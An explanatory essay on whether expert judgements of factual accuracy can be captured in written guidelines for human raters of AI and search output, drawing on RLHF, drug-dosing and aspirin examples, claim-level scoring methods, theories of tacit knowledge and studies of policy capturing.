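# Can Human Judgements of Factual Accuracy Be Written Down as Rules for Raters?

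## What rater guidelines are for, and how expert judgement might escape them

Rater guidelines are the written instructions that search companies and AI developers give to raters, the people they pay to judge what a search engine or an AI model produces. Research papers also call raters "annotators" or "labellers". Among other things, raters give answers an accuracy label, which marks them as correct, incorrect or somewhere in between. Companies use ratings to measure their systems and, with AI models, to train them. They write guidelines because if thousands of raters each applied their own standard, nobody could meaningfully combine their labels.

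A guideline can make raters consistent without making them experts. Suppose a rater with no medical training is given a chatbot's answer about an elderly patient whose kidneys filter 62 millilitres of blood a minute, somewhat below normal. The doctor has listed the patient's five medicines with their doses and asked whether any dose should change. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) gives this question as an example of those put to four chatbots. Suppose the rater must also follow the rule that Google reportedly gave to raters of its Gemini chatbot in December 2024. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, those raters could no longer skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the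 subject was outside their field.

This rater can check that the answer covers all five medicines, that its links open and that its tone is suitable. A pharmacist would notice that the question leaves out facts the right dose can depend on: what each medicine is for, how the patient takes it and for how long, body weight, dialysis, and whether the kidney trouble is acute or chronic. Barbonus and colleagues list these facts and say they left them out to keep the cases comparable. An answer that names a dose without raising any of them may be wrong for this patient, but the untrained rater has no reason to mark it down. Google's defence was that such raters can still give useful feedback on matters like formatting, which is fair. But the rule also relies on raters to know which parts they understand, and someone who does not know that body weight matters will not notice that it is missing.

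### How a rating reaches a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for training on ratings. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

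The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that winners get higher numbers than losers. For a prompt x, a winner y_w and a loser y_l, it minimises

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over all pairs. Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

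In the last step, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The formula has no term for truth. The score r reflects only which outputs people preferred, so a wrong dose lowers an answer's score to the extent that raters noticed such errors and minded them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. The procedure did make the model more truthful in some respects. On tasks where the output should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But raters can check those outputs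 against the supplied text, which they don't have for a question about a drug dose.

Search companies say they use ratings differently. Google, for example, says that its ratings measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect where a page appears. It says that more than 10,000 raters work from its public guidelines, which run to over 170 pages. In a typical test, a rater sees two sets of results for one query, one from the current system and one from a proposed change, and judges how well each serves the query.

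Google's statement that ratings do not directly affect search rankings can be true even though the company uses them to train ranking models. A trial exhibit that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) published from its antitrust case against Google lists several models that the company trained or fine-tuned on rating data, including RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbedBERT. According to PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*, Google's Pandu Nayak testified that RankEmbed uses 70 days of search logs together with scores from human raters. A low rating does not push down the page that received it, but the ratings together help to train models that rank pages in general. When Engadget asked about the Gemini raters, Google again said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", which leaves open whether the ratings in aggregate are used for anything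 beyond measurement. An error that raters regularly miss can therefore affect how a search system ranks pages, just as it can affect a model trained with RLHF.

### Why a rule may fail to carry a judgement

The simplest reason guidelines might miss an expert's judgement is that nobody asked the expert. *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, from the American pharmacists' association ASHP, describes a 2023 study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid interacts with verapamil, a blood pressure medicine. ChatGPT replied that no one had reported an interaction, but taking the two together can lower blood pressure too much. A pharmacist can explain this in one sentence, which a guideline writer can copy. The same is true of body weight and dialysis in the kidney case. Filling such gaps takes time and money, but they don't raise difficult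 questions about the nature of expertise.

Sometimes, though, experts cannot explain a judgement even when asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a familiar face at once but struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Tacit knowledge is what a person can use in judging but has not stated, or cannot state, as a rule. A pharmacist might feel that a prescription looks wrong some seconds before finding a reason, and that reason may not be what prompted the feeling. Further questions may only produce more reasons of that kind.

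Someone else may be able to write down the parts of expert judgement that experts cannot explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used records of mathematics tutoring in which novice and expert tutors responded to the same pupils' mistakes. They had a language model infer the experts' decision steps from those responses, then gave the steps to people who had never tutored mathematics. This group came closer to the experts' scores than a comparison group given steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. The study is weak evidence about judgements of fact, because it scored tutoring replies for usefulness, care and how human they sounded, and the inferred steps mainly captured how experts word a response. It does show that rules can include parts of expert judgement that experts leave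 out of their own explanations.

The most radical possibility is that no finite set of rules would be enough, whoever wrote them. Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot work out how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others might not help, because he could apply that one stupidly too. If every intelligent act first required intelligently consulting a rule, no intelligent act could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, restates the argument in terms of instructions. If every skill rested on instructions, applying them would require a higher set of instructions, and so on without end, so some skills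 must work without guidance.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a related example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher shows a pupil how to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes he is continuing in the same way. What he writes is consistent with the examples he had seen. Raters learn guidelines largely from worked examples, and any set of examples can be read in a way its writer never imagined.

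Philosophers dispute how much the regress proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one reply: a driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deliberately thinking about it. If people can use facts in this way, the regress never starts, and skill might consist of knowing facts after all. This is a good reply to Ryle's theory of mind, but it is less helpful to someone writing a guideline, because a new rater does begin by reading a sentence and working out whether it fits the case. The rater learns to apply the rule without deliberating only through practice, and by then has acquired something that the guideline does not contain.

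Ryle allowed that it is always possible in principle to state the reasons why a skilled person succeeds, so his argument does not rule out putting expertise into words. It shows that applying a rule always takes some judgement, but not how much. The rule "Mark the answer incorrect if the daily dose exceeds the maximum on the label" leaves the rater little to judge. "Mark the answer down if it omits clinically important information" leaves nearly everything to the rater, because deciding what is clinically important is itself the pharmacist's skill.

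The number of combinations is also a practical problem. Patients in the kidney study went home with 11.4 medicines on average, and 11 medicines form 55 pairs that might interact, before anyone considers weight or dialysis. A list covering every combination would be finite, but no rater could use it unaided.

### Agreement is not correctness

A company that has written a guideline can test its reliability, meaning whether raters who apply it independently give the same labels, or its validity, meaning whether the labels are right. Reliability is much easier to measure because it requires only a second rater, while validity requires a trustworthy answer to compare the labels with.

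Even reliability depends on what raters have to decide. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) gave three doctors, with one, four and 23 years of experience, 70 real questions about drug treatment from a German hospital. Each question came with two answers, one from the hospital's physicians and one from ChatGPT 3.5, the free version in 2023. The doctors agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was only 0.486 on whether an answer contained a factual error.

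The three doctors found errors in 32, 23 and 39 of the chatbot's answers. The doctors who flagged 23 and 39 must have disagreed on at least 16 answers, and one of them was wrong each time unless they meant different things by "error". They may have, since some of the errors they marked in the physicians' answers were omissions rather than false statements. Their high agreement on preference should also be given less weight, because all three could nearly always tell which answer came from the chatbot, although nobody had told them. Still, the gap between their agreement on preference and their agreement on errors matters for RLHF, where a ranking records which output the rater preferred and not whether it was true.

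High agreement between raters is necessary for high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. When two raters label answers as correct or incorrect, exactly one is right whenever they disagree, and both are right or both are wrong whenever they agree. If they agree on a share A of the answers, their average accuracy must therefore lie between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. At A = 0.6 they cannot average better than 80%, while at A = 1 their accuracy can be anything from zero to 100%.

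The kidney study comes close to a real example. Barbonus and colleagues wrote a nine-item score for chatbots' answers about doses. Five items are worth up to four points each: completeness, the presence of references, their suitability, the correctness of the recommended dose and its precision. A sixth gives one point for disclaimers and referrals, and the other three deduct points for padding, misused terms and poor phrasing. Agreement between raters was 0.971 on Cohen's kappa, which is read much like alpha, and the researchers considered this high enough for a single pharmacist to do the main scoring. Members of an expert panel also agreed well with one another (0.906 on a measure of consistency), but the correlation between the written score and the panel's median rating was 0.650. With only ten pilot patients, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.012 to 0.912, so the score may correlate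 with expert opinion strongly or hardly at all.

The allocation of points suggests one way a score could differ from an expert's judgement. References account for eight of the 21 points, as many as the two dosing items together. An answer with faultless doses but no references can therefore earn at most 13 points, the same as an answer that fails both dosing items but does everything else well. Two raters could agree on both totals, though only one of the answers would be safe to follow. Barbonus and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that chatbots regularly lost points over references when their advice was sound and would typically have done no harm.

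Raters can also agree because they share a blind spot. Suppose each of three raters misses 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, a majority vote misses about 22%, and a vote of five such raters about 16%. If they all miss the same 30%, for example because none of them knows that verapamil and Paxlovid interact, the vote still misses 30%, and adding raters with the same gap doesn't help. Shared errors also do more harm in training, because random mistakes partly cancel out across thousands of comparisons, while a reward model learns the mistakes that raters make consistently.

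Detecting an error that raters share requires a standard from outside the group, and choosing one takes some thought even in a field as well documented as drug dosing. Barbonus and colleagues used a German dosing database and the official product information for each drug. When these conflicted, they preferred the more recent source. If that didn't resolve the conflict, they turned to clinical guidelines, original publications and the European Medicines Agency.

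## Deciding what raters should count as accurate

Before anyone can check answers against a dosing database, someone has to decide what the check should test. A guideline can use one of four definitions of an accurate statement: it is true, a given source supports it, it agrees with expert consensus, or it does not mislead the reader. These definitions give most statements the same label, but they can give different labels to the same sentence of medical advice.

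Suppose a 55-year-old asks a chatbot how to avoid a heart attack, and part of the answer reads, "Adults aged 50 to 59 with a 10% or greater risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years should start taking low-dose aspirin." The chatbot cites the main paragraph of *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016), by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that issues recommendations on preventive care. The panel did recommend this in 2016, but only for people who were not at increased risk of bleeding, could expect to live at least ten more years and were willing to take aspirin daily for that long.

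The page is still online, marked as out of date. Its replacement, USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), makes aspirin an individual decision for people aged 40 to 59 with that level of risk, and advises against starting it at 60 or over. The new advice also excludes people at increased risk of bleeding, such as those who have had a stomach ulcer. The chatbot's sentence therefore has a real source, but it is out of date and could harm a reader with a history of ulcers.

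### True of the world

A rater who applies this definition has to find out how things are from whatever evidence exists. For aspirin, that means weighing trial results. The USPSTF pooled trials of low-dose aspirin and found 12% lower odds of a non-fatal heart attack and 58% higher odds of major bleeding in the stomach or gut. The balance between the two depends on how common each event is among people of a given age and risk, so a rater can't just subtract one percentage from the other. The panel commissioned a computer simulation to estimate the balance, and it showed a modest net benefit for people aged 40 to 59 with a 10% or greater risk.

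A rater with a search engine and a few minutes could not repeat that work. Even a perfect simulation would not settle whether people "should" start aspirin, because the answer depends partly on how much a person fears a heart attack compared with a serious bleed. The panel cites this as a reason to leave the decision to patients and their doctors. One careful rater could mark the sentence incorrect because it turns a personal choice into an instruction, and another could mark it correct because the average benefit is real.

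In principle, this definition excludes every false statement, but raters will still accept falsehoods that they believe or cannot check, so it requires more knowledge from them than the other three definitions do. It also allows true statements that leave out something the reader needs.

### Supported by a source

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, replaced the question of truth with a narrower one. Their test is called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It asks whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where s is the system's statement and P is the passage it cites. Raters apply it in steps:

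1. The rater sees the answer and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether everything in the answer is understandable. The researchers hid the source at this stage because raters might otherwise use it to fill in what the answer left unclear.
2. The rater works out what the answer means in context. After a question about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.
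3. The rater reads the source and decides whether all of that information follows from it. A passage giving Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) is enough. The whole answer fails if it is misleadingly worded, changes even a slight detail or lacks important context.

Raters can also flag an item and skip it, for instance if they would need expert knowledge to understand the source.

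The aspirin sentence passes on its wording, since the cited paragraph contains the age range, the level of risk, the drug and the advice. A strict rater might still fail it for omitting the condition about bleeding. But the paragraph also limits the advice to patients willing to take aspirin for ten years, and few people would fail the sentence for omitting that. The rater has to know which missing condition is important. If the chatbot had included the one about bleeding, the sentence would pass more easily but still be out of date. Rashkin and colleagues accept this limit. They avoid judging whether statements are true and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

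The test can also fail true statements. On a set of news articles, a system that copied sentences from each article passed 99.4% of the time, while the highlights journalists had written for the same articles passed only 54.1% of the time. A highlight fails if it adds anything the article doesn't support, even if the addition is correct.

Applying this definition mostly requires careful reading, and expertise can get in the way. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, found that human judges occasionally gave full marks to sentences that the cited passage did not support at all. They suspect the judges were relying on their own knowledge of the topic. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found the same weakness in language models, which tended to accept correct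 information that was missing from the source. Careful reading is also difficult. When these researchers re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent with their source, they found errors in 128.

The option to skip difficult sources matters more for questions about drugs than for questions about pop music. A lay rater might flag a drug's official product information as too difficult, and the ratings would then leave out many of the answers where a mistake is hardest to spot.

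### In line with expert consensus

Under this definition, the rater finds out what the relevant experts currently believe and compares the answer with it. The aspirin sentence is incorrect because the panel withdrew that advice in 2022. A lay rater can easily reach this label if the guideline instructs them to use the panel's latest recommendation. Without that instruction, the rater has to know which body to consult, whether it has changed its advice and whether other experts agree with it.

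The definition counts a false claim as accurate if the experts share the mistake. In 2016 a rater would have marked the aspirin sentence correct, because the panel's recommendation then covered colorectal cancer as well as heart disease. By 2022 the panel considered the evidence on cancer inadequate. In one large trial, women who took aspirin had a lower rate of colorectal cancer after 17.5 years, but the effect did not persist in follow-up to 26 years. An accuracy label based on consensus therefore needs a date, and a company that trains a model on old labels may teach it outdated medical claims.

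Raters who check such answers with a language model face a similar problem. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 medical questions from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the consensus had changed over time. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

An answer can also be only partly up to date. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave models the revised guidelines and checked whether their answers reflected the changes. In 90.8% of its answers, one small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised that the guidance had changed, but it fully incorporated the change in only 58.5%. For example, an answer about aspirin could mention the 2022 revision and the individual decision but keep the old age range of 50 to 59. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the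 answers and found 144 that incorporated the change incompletely, of which 61 were clinically incorrect. For the other 83, a rater would have to decide whether an incomplete update matters.

### Not misleading to the reader

Here the rater has to predict what a reader will believe after reading the answer. The aspirin sentence is misleading for a 55-year-old who once had an ulcer and takes "should start" as an instruction. To see this, the rater needs to know that aspirin causes bleeding and that an ulcer raises the risk. The 2022 recommendation also lists liver disease, smoking and regular use of some common painkillers as risk factors for bleeding, and a reader may not think to mention any of them.

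Some experimental evidence suggests that true statements can lead readers to wrong conclusions, though the readers tested were language models. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models could answer correctly unaided and added a statement that was true but did not apply to the case. The models then switched to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time, while a false statement that did apply misled them 75% of the time. A rater who checked only for truth would catch the false statements but pass the true ones, even though those sometimes misled the models too.

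This definition comes closest to what a patient needs, but a rater who uses it alone has no rule for which omissions to count, because every short answer leaves something out and almost any omission could mislead somebody. A rater who takes "misleading" to mean "likely to cause a bad decision" may also accept a false but harmless simplification. Guidelines can combine this definition with another, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it told the InstructGPT contractors that a "truthful" answer is accurate and doesn't mislead the user.

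### Splitting an answer into claims

Whichever definition a guideline adopts, a long answer is likely to satisfy it in some places and not in others. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore divided each answer into atomic claims, short statements carrying one fact each. For an answer y, with A_y as its list of claims and C as the source that raters check against, the score is

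f(y) = (number of claims in A_y that C supports) / (number of claims in A_y)

A model's overall score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The researchers asked models for biographies of 183 people and had raters check the claims against Wikipedia. Raters could also mark a claim as irrelevant, which counted against the model. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

Splitting an answer into claims makes its score more sensitive to how much of the answer is wrong. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues corrupted correct answers to 100 questions in four steps, each adding more errors. A measure that compared individual claims followed the decline in accuracy more closely than language models that gave each answer one overall score.

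The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. The USPSTF's website does not, since one page supports the aspirin sentence and another replaces it.

A score that weights every claim equally doesn't reflect how much each claim matters. If an answer makes nine correct claims and recommends one dangerously wrong dose, it scores 90%. Adding ten correct remarks about the drug's history raises the score to 95%, even though the dose is just as dangerous.

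The formula ignores omissions because it counts only what the answer contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose claims are nearly all correct, but which describes her exclusion from the line of succession without saying how she returned to it and became queen. To measure omissions, somebody has to write a list of what the answer should contain. Ignoring omissions is a serious gap in medicine, where evaluations find they are the most common failure in AI-written summaries of patient records, according to *OmitEHR* (2026).

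Language models used as judges are also poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on AI-written notes of medical consultations, and neither rewording the instructions nor letting several judges vote made them usable. Listing the facts in the transcript and having the judge decide whether each one appeared in the note worked much better. But this method needs a source such as a transcript, which a question about a drug dose doesn't have. For hospital summaries, *OmitEHR* offers a partial substitute for such a list. Its system learned which facts matter from summaries clinicians wrote before language models were common, so nobody had to write out the criteria.

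Splitting can also remove the conditions that make a claim true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A splitter may produce "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits the date and the exclusion. But if everything stays in one claim, one wrong year makes the whole claim false.

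Their solution keeps a core statement and attaches its conditions as separate items, with the core and each condition worth one point. The aspirin sentence has a core (adults should start low-dose aspirin) and two conditions (age and risk), so it scores three out of three against the 2016 page. Against the 2022 page it could still score two out of three, even though the advice itself changed. Leaving out the condition about bleeding does not lower the score in either case. On the biographies that Min and colleagues collected, TriQua's scores were only slightly closer to human ones than those of earlier methods, and biographies seldom contain advice that depends on conditions like these.

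The splitter can lose an answer's level of certainty in the same way. The 2022 recommendation concludes "with moderate certainty" that aspirin has a small net benefit for people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk. An answer might say that aspirin clearly benefits them. If the splitter reduces this to "aspirin benefits people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk", the source supports the claim and the answer isn't penalised for exaggerating.

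Finally, claims that are each true can be false when combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a model-written biography of Dick Hanley that gave the birth date of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee propose grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checking the whole group against that person's page. Scored this way, a biography of John Hemming that combined three men fell from 100% to 71%.

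Their method would not catch a misleading order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in accurate summaries so that they suggested false causes. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, which had come first. The researchers measured how reliably each method scored the accurate summaries above the rearranged ones. FActScore's result was 50.45%, where chance is 50%. A stronger language model would not help much if it still checked each event separately, because both versions contain the same events. Partly for this reason, Rashkin and colleagues had their raters judge whole summaries, but this gives an answer with one bad phrase the same label as one that is entirely wrong.

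### Two labels or more

A scale with a middle category lets raters mark an answer as partly right without splitting it, but judges have the most trouble agreeing on when to use that category. Thakur and colleagues compared human judges with the language model GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, using the labels "full support", "partial support" and "no support". The human and the model gave the same label 56% of the time. Based on their published breakdown, both chose "full support" in 54% of the cases where at least one did, compared with 35% for "no support" and 25% for "partial support".

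The wording of the labels probably contributed to the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judge. "No support" was for passages that were "completely irrelevant", and "partial support" was for those that backed up some of the sentence. A passage on the right topic that supports nothing in the sentence fits neither description. GPT-4o sometimes labelled such passages "partial support", and the most common disagreement was over passages it labelled "partial" and the human judge labelled "none". Min and colleagues avoided a "partial support" label because they considered its definition subjective. If a sentence is split into atomic claims, raters can judge each claim separately and partial support can be calculated as the fraction of claims supported, although someone still has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins.

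Scales that run from "true" through "mostly true" and "misleading" to "false" also combine two different questions. "Mostly true" describes how much of a statement is right, while "misleading" describes its effect on a reader, and an entirely true statement can still be misleading. Three raters who all understood the aspirin sentence correctly could therefore rate it differently. One might call it mostly true because nearly all its details match the cited page, another misleading because of the ulcer patients, and a third false because the panel has replaced the advice. A guideline could avoid this by having raters judge separately whether the source supports the statement, whether the source is current, and whether the statement omits a condition that would change the advice for some readers.

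### What each definition leaves to the rater

Each definition turns a different part of the judgement into something that a rater can look up.

| Definition | Label for the aspirin sentence | What a rule can settle | What the rater still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of the world | Disputed | Which kinds of evidence to consult | What the evidence shows, and whether the claim is one that evidence can settle |
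| Supported by the source | Supported, unless the missing bleeding condition counts as important | Whether each stated detail appears in the source | What the answer means, and which missing context is important |
| In line with expert consensus | Incorrect since 2022 | Which body to follow, and which of its statements is current | What to do when experts differ or an answer is only partly updated |
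| Not misleading | Misleading for people at increased risk of bleeding | Whether the answer mentions conditions on a prepared list | Who the readers are, and what the list has missed |

More of the judgement can be written as rules when accuracy means support from a source, which helps to explain why researchers favour that definition. But it leaves out whether the source is right. The other definitions include that question, so they need someone who knows the subject, though that person doesn't have to be the rater. As with Paxlovid and verapamil, a pharmacist could write the missing rule: "An answer that recommends aspirin must mention the risk of bleeding." But the next drug would need a different warning, and the pharmacist would have to think of that one too.

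## Getting experts to state how they judge

A company that wants such rules can ask a pharmacist to write down everything she checks. Her list will probably be incomplete, because she won't think to mention some checks and may not know that she makes others. Researchers have tried to recover the missing checks since at least the 1970s, when they were building expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules.

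### Interviews and the bottleneck

An expert system for pharmacists might contain the rule that if a patient takes verapamil and the doctor prescribes Paxlovid, the program should warn of low blood pressure. To get rules like this, an interviewer called a knowledge engineer questioned a specialist, wrote rules from the answers, ran them on test cases and showed the specialist the program's mistakes.

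Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work, called this step the bottleneck. A computer could apply hundreds of rules in moments, but somebody had to get each rule from a busy specialist, and a rule that sounded complete could fail on the next case. Knowledge engineers also tended to choose the if-then format before asking experts for "the rules" they used, although some of what the experts knew did not fit that format.

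In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff drew on his company's experience to suggest that getting experts to state how they judge may be simple, difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. A pharmacist can easily state the maximum daily dose on a drug's label, but would find it far harder to explain a feeling that a prescription looks wrong.

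What experts report also depends on how they are questioned. In an ordinary interview, the knowledge engineer asks how the expert checks a dose, and the expert may just describe the textbook procedure. In a think-aloud session, the expert works through real cases and says whatever comes to mind. This can reveal the order of the checks and any checks the textbook omits, but an expert who sees the answer at once has little to report. Cognitive task analysis uses semi-structured interviews, often about particular incidents. The interviewer might ask the pharmacist what she noticed first about the last prescription she refused to fill, and what a new colleague would have missed.

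*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. The researchers then went through specific incidents with them and compiled a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a guideline writer who relied on general medical knowledge would have got them backwards. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and researchers turned them into a training programme for new staff. Agreement from more nurses is weaker evidence than a count of how many babies with those signs proved to be infected, but the interviews clearly produced a list that the nurses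 could not have written unprompted.

### Which tacit knowledge affects accuracy

The interviews turned much of what the nurses knew but could not put into words into a list that a new nurse could study. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates tacit knowledge that people could articulate with some effort from tacit knowledge that is much harder to articulate. He distinguishes three kinds, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

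Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers of his book, mentions secrecy as one cause and "mismatched saliences" as another, meaning that the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear. For example, a pharmacist might never mention body weight because all her colleagues know about it. Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something physical, such as balancing on a bicycle, without being able to describe how. Collins thinks that people could in principle make both kinds explicit.

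Collective tacit knowledge depends on a group's shared sense of what is appropriate in a given context. Collins gives the example of a master baker, much of whose work machines can take over, although they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Collins does not expect incremental advances on present knowledge to put such knowledge into rules, though he allows that somebody may one day find a scientific explanation of social life that would do so.

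Much of what an untrained rater misses in an answer about drugs is probably relational knowledge, which experts could write down, such as the interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil. Somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, matters little when raters judge text. Collective knowledge, which people learn by taking part in a community, matters wherever a guideline uses words such as "important", "misleading" or "close enough". Suppose a chatbot describes a kidney filtration rate of 62 as "about 60". Nobody would call this an error in conversation, but it could be one if the dosing advice changes at 60. Pharmacists learn which approximations are acceptable by working with other pharmacists, and a guideline can list only some of the cases.

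Turner (2013) objects in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that Collins's evidence concerns social interaction and does not establish that any knowledge is collective. If Turner is right, each pharmacist forms her own habits of judgement through contact with other pharmacists, and two good pharmacists' habits might differ slightly. A guideline writer would then have to choose between those habits, or ask several pharmacists and look for what they share.

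Collins's categories are also easier to apply in hindsight. He points out that the three kinds usually occur together, and that relational knowledge feels like the others until somebody puts it into words. When a pharmacist hesitates over an answer and cannot say why, the interviewer doesn't know whether any question would bring out the reason.

### Building a model of the judge

Psychologists have a way to find an expert's rules without asking for an explanation. In policy capturing, they record many of the expert's verdicts and calculate which features of the cases best predict them. Suppose a pharmacist scores 200 chatbot answers from 0 to 10. A researcher records the same features, or cues, for every answer: how far the dose is from the reference, how many relevant facts about the patient are missing, how many references the answer gives. Linear regression then finds the weights that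 bring this formula as close as possible to the pharmacist's scores:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_K x_K

Each x is the value of one cue and each b is its weight. The weights are the pharmacist's "policy". They might show that she deducts four points for a missing interaction and almost nothing for missing references, even if she says in an interview that references matter. The pharmacists who gave references eight of the 21 points in their score for kidney dosing could have used this method to check whether their expert panel gave references that much weight.

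Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such a formula can be more accurate than the expert it imitates. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had studied the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each with scores on 11 scales, and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. Goldberg measured accuracy against the diagnosis, psychotic or neurotic, that clinicians at seven hospitals and clinics had given each patient. Psychologists generally believed that this diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scales, which implied that a weighted sum would do badly.

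The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, while the typical formula reached 0.31. Goldberg built each formula from one psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. Even when he built the formulas from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than their psychologists 72% of the time.

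This happened because people apply their own rules inconsistently. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, but a formula always gives it the same score. An equation from earlier work on judgement separates the parts:

accuracy of the expert = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

accuracy of the formula = G·Re

Re is the highest correlation with the truth that any weighted sum of the cues can have. G measures how closely the expert's policy matches that best sum. Rs measures how closely the expert's verdicts follow that policy. C measures whether the verdicts still track the truth beyond what the weighted sums explain.

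Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for G and 0.46 for Re, which multiply to 0.31, the accuracy of the typical formula. Rs was 0.77, so inconsistency lowered that to about 0.24. C was 0.08, which added back less than 0.05 and brought the total to roughly the 0.28 that the psychologists achieved. They noticed something the formula missed, but they gained less from it than they lost through inconsistency.

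An expert can get a high C by using a rule that is easy to state, so C doesn't measure tacit knowledge alone. For example, verapamil and Paxlovid may each be safe for a patient while the combination isn't. A guideline can state this in one sentence, but a weighted sum with one cue for each drug cannot represent it. A low C does suggest that experts gained little from anything they used beyond the weighted sum, whether tacit or not.

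The result also holds outside psychiatry. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and nearly 320,000 judgements. On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the truth, and formulas based on those judgements correlated an estimated 0.64. People weighted the cues fairly well (G averaged 0.81) but did not follow their own weights closely (Rs averaged 0.80). The published version (2008) counts 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little.

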